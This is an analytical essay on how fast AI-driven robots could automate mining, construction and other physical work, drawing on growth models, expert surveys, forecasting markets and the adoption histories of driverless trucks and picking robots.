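In the series, the author accepts that some tasks would be hard to automate. Machines can cut, strip and join wires, but none can route a whole wiring harness (the bundle of cables in a car, for example), because cables flop about. Robots would also struggle with work done by feel in places nobody can see into. The author guesses that a few per cent of tasks are beyond any machine we could build now.

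Better design could remove some of this work. A technician can swap a failed module and send it to a workshop, as airlines and data centres already do, and new factories could use connectors made for robots. People would still have to do this work on older equipment.

The evidence on construction is thinner. The series has not assessed building tasks one by one, but judges that most are coarse, heavy work that machines should be able to do. Bedrock's excavators are an example. But Monumental's robots still need masons to fit lintels, and the series expects the pipes, wiring and equipment inside a building to be harder to automate than its shell.

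### Which delays could AI remove?

The history of field machines is a useful test, because some of their delays came from weak software and others did not.

| Cause of delay | Example | How much AI could remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak control software | Excavators that can't do delicate digging | Most |
| Adapting to each new site | Retraining a bricklaying robot to recognise black bricks | Most |
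| Slow or clumsy machine bodies | A suction cup that needs a second to grip an apple | Some, after building and testing new designs |
| Buyers' caution | Nine years before Rio Tinto's driverless trucks moved a quarter of its material | Some |
| Permits and safety rules | California's rule that tractors need an operator | The paperwork, but not the hours of safe operation |
| Supply chains | Years-long queues for power transformers | Some, but not quickly |
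| Long-lived equipment | Apple trees that stay productive for decades | Little, though retrofitting helps with vehicles |
| Growing seasons | One apple harvest a year | Almost none |
| Declining ore grades | Copper ore that has fallen from about 2% metal to 0.5% since 1900 | Only part of the extra cost |

The balance between these causes differs by industry. Better AI could have eliminated much of the 14-year gap between the haul-truck trials of 1994 and the first commercial system. It would have done less to speed up Rio Tinto's conversion afterwards, because the trucks already worked. In fruit picking, engineers have spent nearly all of the past 40 years trying to make a machine good enough to buy.

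Capable AI would therefore help most where robots have made the least progress. This supports the argument for an industrial explosion, as long as robots are limited by their control software and not their bodies. Teleoperation can partly test this. If a skilled person can do the job through the robot at a useful speed, the body is good enough and better software could take over. Failure is harder to interpret, because the remote controls may be the cause.

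Binder expects slow adoption to delay automation by only a few years, and compares AI workers to newly arrived skilled labourers, who can start at once. Rio Tinto's 18-year conversion to driverless trucks is evidence against this, but those trucks cut costs only modestly. A robot that paid for itself in weeks would give buyers a much stronger reason to adopt it quickly. China's driverless fleet also grew much faster than Rio Tinto's, though driverless trucks are still only about a tenth of the country's mine trucks.

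Binder argues that some state would allow the robots, because any state that banned them would lose the investment to its neighbours. This argument is more convincing for factories than for mines, which have to be where the ore is. The faster scenarios in *The AI Industrial Explosion* assume that regulation takes no time and leave out order backlogs, so a transformer counts as three months' work even if the customer would wait years for delivery. They keep some physical delays, such as the time concrete takes to cure, and cut the time for farming and forestry by only 20%.

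MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up technology enormously but unevenly, with mathematics and simulation accelerating most and fields that need slow or expensive experiments lagging. Field robotics belongs largely in the second group, because faster desk work does not shorten physical tests, such as trying a new gripper in mud.

### Energy, minerals and construction time

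Oil is the clearest natural limit. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, building the capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil. With factories running day and night, switching to electricity would slow growth, raising the doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.4 with nuclear power or 1.5 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

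The series later proposes a solar system built from thin panels designed to last one year. In about ten days, it could produce the energy needed to make another like it, while today's panels take roughly a year. When the factories needed to build it are included, capacity could double in a few weeks. These figures are calculations on paper, and the design uses a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at large scale.

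Minerals seem to be a weaker constraint. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that if the economy grew tenfold, miners would be digging ore with only 0.15% copper and would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. But mining is only about 1% of output, so even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed five times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only from 0.788 to 0.780 a year. Aluminium could also replace copper in most wiring. The equipment estimate becomes unreliable below about 0.1% copper, where the metal is locked inside ordinary rock and may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract.

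Opening a mine takes a long time even when the ore is good. A critic of Davidson and Hadshar noted that exploration and feasibility studies normally take over a decade, and planning and construction take about four more years. The reply was that a three-year construction time doesn't limit growth to one doubling every three years, since builders can start eight times as many mines in each cycle as in the one before.

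The reply is right, but waiting does slow growth. If all new capital took L years to come into use, the growth rate g would satisfy

g = g₀ × e^(−gL)

where g₀ is the rate without delays. Starting from 0.79 a year, a three-year delay on everything would raise the doubling time from 0.9 years to 2.2, and a ten-year delay would raise it to 4.3. Since few things take as long as a mine, the effect on the whole economy should be much smaller. The first wait is harder to avoid, because a mine that someone starts planning today can't contribute to the first few doublings.

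Ordinary construction times matter less than they seem to. The average large American factory takes about two years to build, but the builder spends the money gradually, so the average dollar is spent about one year before the factory is finished. In the series, a one-year delay for buildings adds about three months to the doubling time.

Advanced chips may be a more serious problem. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought chipmaking could hold everything back, because it is very complex and its suppliers are slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the capital to be the bottleneck, but had not studied them in detail and said the input-output tables might obscure the problem by grouping chips into a larger industry. Even with a small share of spending, chips could still be a bottleneck if nothing else can do the same job. An input-output table can show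 what chips cost, but not how long it would take to train engineers or build more of the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

### The premises that matter most

The growth arithmetic is the least controversial part of the argument. Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automating research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, start from a similar result, based on an AI workforce that can expand rapidly, then consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. The sceptic in Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?* warns that a simplification that is normally harmless in a growth model may cause problems far outside past experience. Binder's tables avoid some of those simplifications, but they still apply 2017 production methods to an economy unlike any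 that has existed.

The conclusion depends mostly on full automation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes it and treats the usual forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that it won't happen. A person who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, since the tables don't show whether a robot will be able to free a seized bolt behind a pump, or how long engineers would need to build one that could.

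The argument also depends on owners continuing to reinvest. One reader wondered who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that countries or companies competing for power could keep building whether or not consumers wanted more. Binder also expects competition to keep reinvestment high, and calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would still double every 20 months. Competition may keep countries in an arms race reinvesting, but a mining company that expects ore prices to collapse has good reason to stop building mines.

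## What does the record of field machines say about when physically capable AI will arrive?

Physically capable AI is AI that, given suitable machines, can do most physical jobs about as well and as cheaply as people. AI could meet this definition years before robots became common in orchards or on building sites, because the definition depends on what AI can do rather than how many robots are in use. Driverless haul trucks don't meet it because they do only one job, and a robot that fitted pipes at ten times a plumber's price would be too expensive to count.

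Many forecasts of "general" or "human-level" AI predict something other than physically capable AI. Some cover only desk work, some add a single test with a robot, and some require an economy that could run without people. Their dates are of little use without checking what each one predicts.

### What AI researchers expected

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. They told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The table gives the years by which the combined answers put the chance at 50%, along with the results of two earlier surveys. The oldest, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents.

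| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap in the last row isn't a reliable measure of the extra time needed for physical work. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do nearly every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. They suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have forecast adoption despite instructions not to. The occupation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have made people more cautious.

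The respondents' examples count against explaining the 2116 date by the difficulty of automating physical work. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to automate, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91), followed by science (77). Neither building nor repair work was among the five most common groups.

The question's format also strongly affected the answers. Half the researchers gave a year for each of three probabilities, and half gave a probability for each of three years. For the every-task milestone, the median answer was 17 years with the first format and 34 with the second.

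### Newer surveys

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such work, warns that expert surveys also suffer from anchoring and selection bias. Questioning the same people repeatedly, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, is a partial remedy. Its latest results on general AI, from April and May 2026, appear in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The paper's definition of general AI excludes physical work. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

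The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and their 75% date was 2065. Without that assumption, the chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, which puts the date at around 2057.

This is ten years later than the 2023 survey's date for every task, although the newer target excludes physical work. The surveys used different panels, and the newer definition is stricter in other ways, so the gap between the dates doesn't measure how much time the need for robots adds to the forecast.

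In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 47% chance that 2030 would most resemble a "moderate" scenario, in which AI completes five-day coding tasks and robots can find their way around homes and do basic chores. Bayesian Investor, a forecaster in the study, says robots in this scenario do the dishes as quickly as people. The scenarios combine advances in desk work and physical work, so none suited someone who expected software to advance much faster than robots.

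### Forecasts with and without a robot

Two long-running questions on the forecasting site Metaculus make a better comparison. The latest median forecast for "weakly general" AI, which needs no robot, is September 2027. The median for "general" AI, which requires robotic ability, is November 2030, and the middle half of forecasts runs from March 2028 to October 2036. The gap of just over three years isn't all due to the robotics requirement, because the second question also has harder language and reasoning tests.

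The medians have also moved in opposite directions. Earlier in 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was June 2028, and it has since come forward by almost ten months. The reference site Longterm Wiki recorded a median of mid-2030 for the general question when OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, was among the leading models. That median has since moved a few months later, despite huge progress in software. Forecasters may now see the robot as the main obstacle, though changes in who forecasts could also explain the shift.

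The required robot would still be far from physically capable. It has to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, which tests its dexterity but not its cost or its ability to work in mud and handle heavy loads. On another Metaculus question, forecasters give a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030, though a slow, unreliable robot might meet that description.

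Forecasts of American employment are much more conservative. In Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the median forecast on 5 December 2026 was that the number of construction workers would fall by 0.7% between 2025 and 2035. The forecast falls were 6.5% for labourers and movers and 10.4% for software developers. The forecasts are very uncertain, and the middle half of the construction forecast runs from a 16% fall to a 12% rise.

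These forecasts can be consistent with general AI in 2030. Nathan Metzger, a professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Construction Workers*, thinks there is a good chance that robots will be able to do all construction jobs by 2035, but he also expects AI-driven growth to require more building. Yann Riviere notes in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* that replacing seven million workers would take "a lot of robots". A small fall in employment by 2035 could therefore mean that robots couldn't do the work, that there were too few of them, or that they were being used to meet extra demand.

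### From first demonstration to wide use

These opinions can be checked against past machines. The table shows how long four of them took to go from an early working demonstration to commercial use, and how far they have spread since.

| Machine | Early demonstration | First commercial use | Years between | Wide use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milking robot | Mid-1980s | 1992 | About 7 | Within 34 years, in northern Europe |
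| Robotaxi | 2009 | 2020 | 11 | Not yet, after 6 years |
| Driverless haul truck | 1994 or earlier | 2008 | At least 14 | 18 years at Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines, not yet in most places |
| Fruit-picking robot | 1985 | None for tree fruit | Over 41 | Not yet |

The median wait for commercial use is about 12 years. Leaving out the fruit-picking robot lowers the median only to 11 years, but it also hides the chance that a machine will still be unsold after four decades.

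Physical Intelligence showed its first general-purpose model in 2024. If commercially solid general-purpose robots take 7 to 14 years from then, they would arrive between 2031 and 2038. That guess covers only the first few jobs they can do well, and most physical jobs would presumably take longer. The table also gives no reason to expect wide use soon after the first sale.

Four cases can't support much more than that, and they are not a random sample. They are well-known machines that attracted decades of effort. Adding robot vacuum cleaners, which went from launch to millions of sales within several years, would make the record look faster, while adding machines that engineers abandoned after one prototype would make it look slower.

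The length of a delay also depends on the starting date chosen. A German research van drove itself along an empty motorway in the 1980s, and counting from then would triple the delay for robotaxis to over 30 years. Finally, most of the delays came before modern neural networks. New robots should progress faster if weak perception caused those delays, but they may not if the causes were wear, cost and cautious buyers.

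### Eighteen years or three?

The haul-truck record supports two very different extrapolations about how fast a working machine spreads. Komatsu launched its system in 2008 and commissioned its 1,000th ultra-class driverless truck in April 2026. At that average pace, a robot launched today would reach 1,000 units in 2044.

China's open-pit coal mines went from 88 driverless vehicles in 2020 to more than 4,000 in 2025, by the coal association's count in Chen and colleagues. The doubling time is

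60 months / log₂(4,000 / 88) = 10.9 months

At that rate, a fleet of 88 reaches 1,000 in a little over three years.

Much of the difference between the Komatsu and Chinese growth rates comes from how they were measured. Komatsu's average doesn't show any acceleration, and the Chinese figures start after the first 88 machines were running. If Komatsu's fleet grew at a constant percentage rate from, say, ten trucks in 2008, it doubled every 2.7 years, which is still about three times the Chinese doubling time. If the world had 10,000 useful general-purpose robots at the end of 2026, it would have 100 million by about 2039 at the Chinese pace and by about 2063 at Komatsu's.

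Komatsu's pace would be the better guide if every customer had to rebuild the site, the machines were large and expensive, and buyers wanted years of proof before they committed. China's pace would be the better guide if the robots worked well before the count began, fit into existing workplaces, and had much of their early cost covered by suppliers, investors or the state. General-purpose robots partly fit the second case. They are cheaper than mine trucks, and China's government and investors are backing them heavily. But they don't yet work well enough at most jobs, so 2026 is too early a starting date for either calculation.

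Even in China, the number of driverless mine trucks can't keep growing at its past pace. They already make up about 10% of the country's mine trucks, which leaves room for only 3.3 more doublings, or three years at the old rate. Judging by EACON's figures for the first half of 2026, the doubling time has lengthened to about 14 months.

Robot factories also take time to build. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that production would lag behind even an overnight jump in capability. Counts of machines are therefore better evidence about when physically capable AI would transform mines and building sites than about when it will exist.

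### How have past forecasts done?

Some old forecasts are too vague to score. In a Pew Research Center survey about the world of 2025, almost all the experts agreed that AI and robotics would make huge advances, but they split evenly on whether this would harm employment. The prediction of huge advances was right about AI, but almost any improvement in robots would have confirmed the part about robotics.

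The 2023 survey is more useful because it named specific tasks. AI researchers expected machines to be able to wire a new home in 17 years, prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal in 22, and solve problems like the Millennium Prize problems in 27. AI already proves publishable theorems, about 19 years ahead of the survey's date of 2045, but no robot can wire a house. The researchers thought electricians would be easier to automate than mathematicians, so they underestimated the capability lag. Erdil correctly predicted the opposite order in December 2024.

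Forecasts for self-driving vehicles have mostly been too optimistic. According to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), early forecasts expected mass adoption in the 2020s. The experts surveyed for McKinsey's *Where to next?* now expect large-scale use of robotaxis in 2030 and viable driverless lorries in 2032, each a year later than in the 2023 survey. Picking robots have also disappointed, as the closure of Abundant Robotics showed.

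Makers of humanoid robots are still building a track record. The Robot Report (2026) reported in January that 1X expected to ship its first household robots to American homes by the end of the year. Meeting that date would show that the company can make and sell robots, but not that the robots do housework without a remote operator.

GlobalData made the opposite mistake with haul trucks, forecasting too few. According to Mining Technology, it predicted close to 5,000 driverless trucks worldwide by the end of 2030, when its count had just risen 84% in a year to 3,832. Reaching 5,000 would have required growth of only 5% a year. GlobalData also expected Chinese coal miners to be running 500 trucks by 2027, although the same article reported that one Chinese company already had 509. EACON estimates that China alone had passed 5,000 by June 2026, more than four years early.

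The record only partly fits the idea that people expect too much from machines that don't work yet and too little from those that have started to spread. China's driverless fleet was already spreading fast in 2025 but fell short of the industry's forecast for that year. The journalist Timothy B. Lee once wrote that Starship's pavement delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, because they worked well and looked useful. Six years later the company is much bigger, but the robots are still far from everywhere, and Lee isn't sure why.

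### Optimists and sceptics

Lee told that story in a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR about a later milestone, "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI whose robots, mines, power plants and chip factories could keep growing if every human died. Their forecasts in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* differ by decades. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never arrives.

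Cotra must expect physically capable AI no later than self-sufficient AI, since self-sufficient AI would need both physical skill and an entire supply chain. Cotra thinks poor control software limits today's humanoids more than poor bodies do. Language models gained many skills at once from training on a very broad range of text, and Cotra expects general-purpose robots to improve in a similar way. Companies will have a strong incentive to automate any job that holds back the supply of AI chips.

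Lee wouldn't be surprised if the cognitive side were ready within ten years, but doubts the machines will be. A prototype may run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals when cut. Lee also expects factories to keep pairing simple robots with people, since having a worker carry parts to a fixed arm is cheaper than buying a robot that walks. People would then still be needed for the last 1% of the work, spread across every mine and cable route in the world.

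Lee and Cotra disagree less about how fast robot numbers will grow than about when that growth will begin. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra suggests extrapolating from annual doublings once a good robot is in production. Starting from 10,000 robots, annual doubling would take a little over 13 years to reach 100 million and almost 17 to reach a billion, which is within Lee's range. Their main disagreement is over whether today's humanoids are early versions of that robot or whether engineers have yet to invent it.

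Other forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are just as far apart. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, while Goldberg doesn't expect robot surgeons and butlers within ten years. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) gives no date in its main conclusions and says the pace will depend on good training data and on combining AI models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world.

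Forecasters can also agree about capability and still expect slow deployment. The forecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects driverless cars to provide less than 7% of ride-hailing by 2027, because companies must work through one city and one set of rules at a time, but he expects them to take nearly the whole market eventually.

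### What should change a forecaster's mind?

Videos of new skills are weak evidence, because a company can film many attempts and publish the best. The measurements below are harder to fake, and most would be available well before employment figures changed.

| Indicator | Would bring the date forward | Would push it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unattended hours | Full shifts without help at unfamiliar sites | Long runs only on one familiar production line |
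| Supervision ratio | 20 or more robots per person, counting remote staff | Fewer than about four slow robots per person |
| Sales | Repeat orders at prices that cover the maker's costs | Orders mainly from governments, laboratories and training centres |
| Learning a new job | Days of preparation | Weeks of extra training for each job |
| Durability | Thousands of hours between major repairs | Frequent returns to the factory |

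No single row is enough to show that physically capable AI has arrived. A robot may run all day unattended because its job is easy, and its price may be low because the supplier is charging little more than cost to win customers, as EACON did until recently. The strongest evidence would be a customer who paid full price for a few robots, used them for a year and then bought many more for a different job.

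Cotra would also track how robotic hands improve, how many humanoids factories make, and how many people the AI supply chain still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, she would move her dates for the robot route to self-sufficiency later. Lee would watch the number, price and repairability of humanoids, and would see a rapid rise in their number as a sign that Lee's view was wrong, even if their hands were still poor.

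If specialised machines do far more of the work in mines and chip factories by 2029 but hardly anyone is buying humanoids, Cotra would count that as progress, since such machines could replace a lot of the remaining human work, while Lee would take it as a sign that the last few per cent of each job still needed a person.
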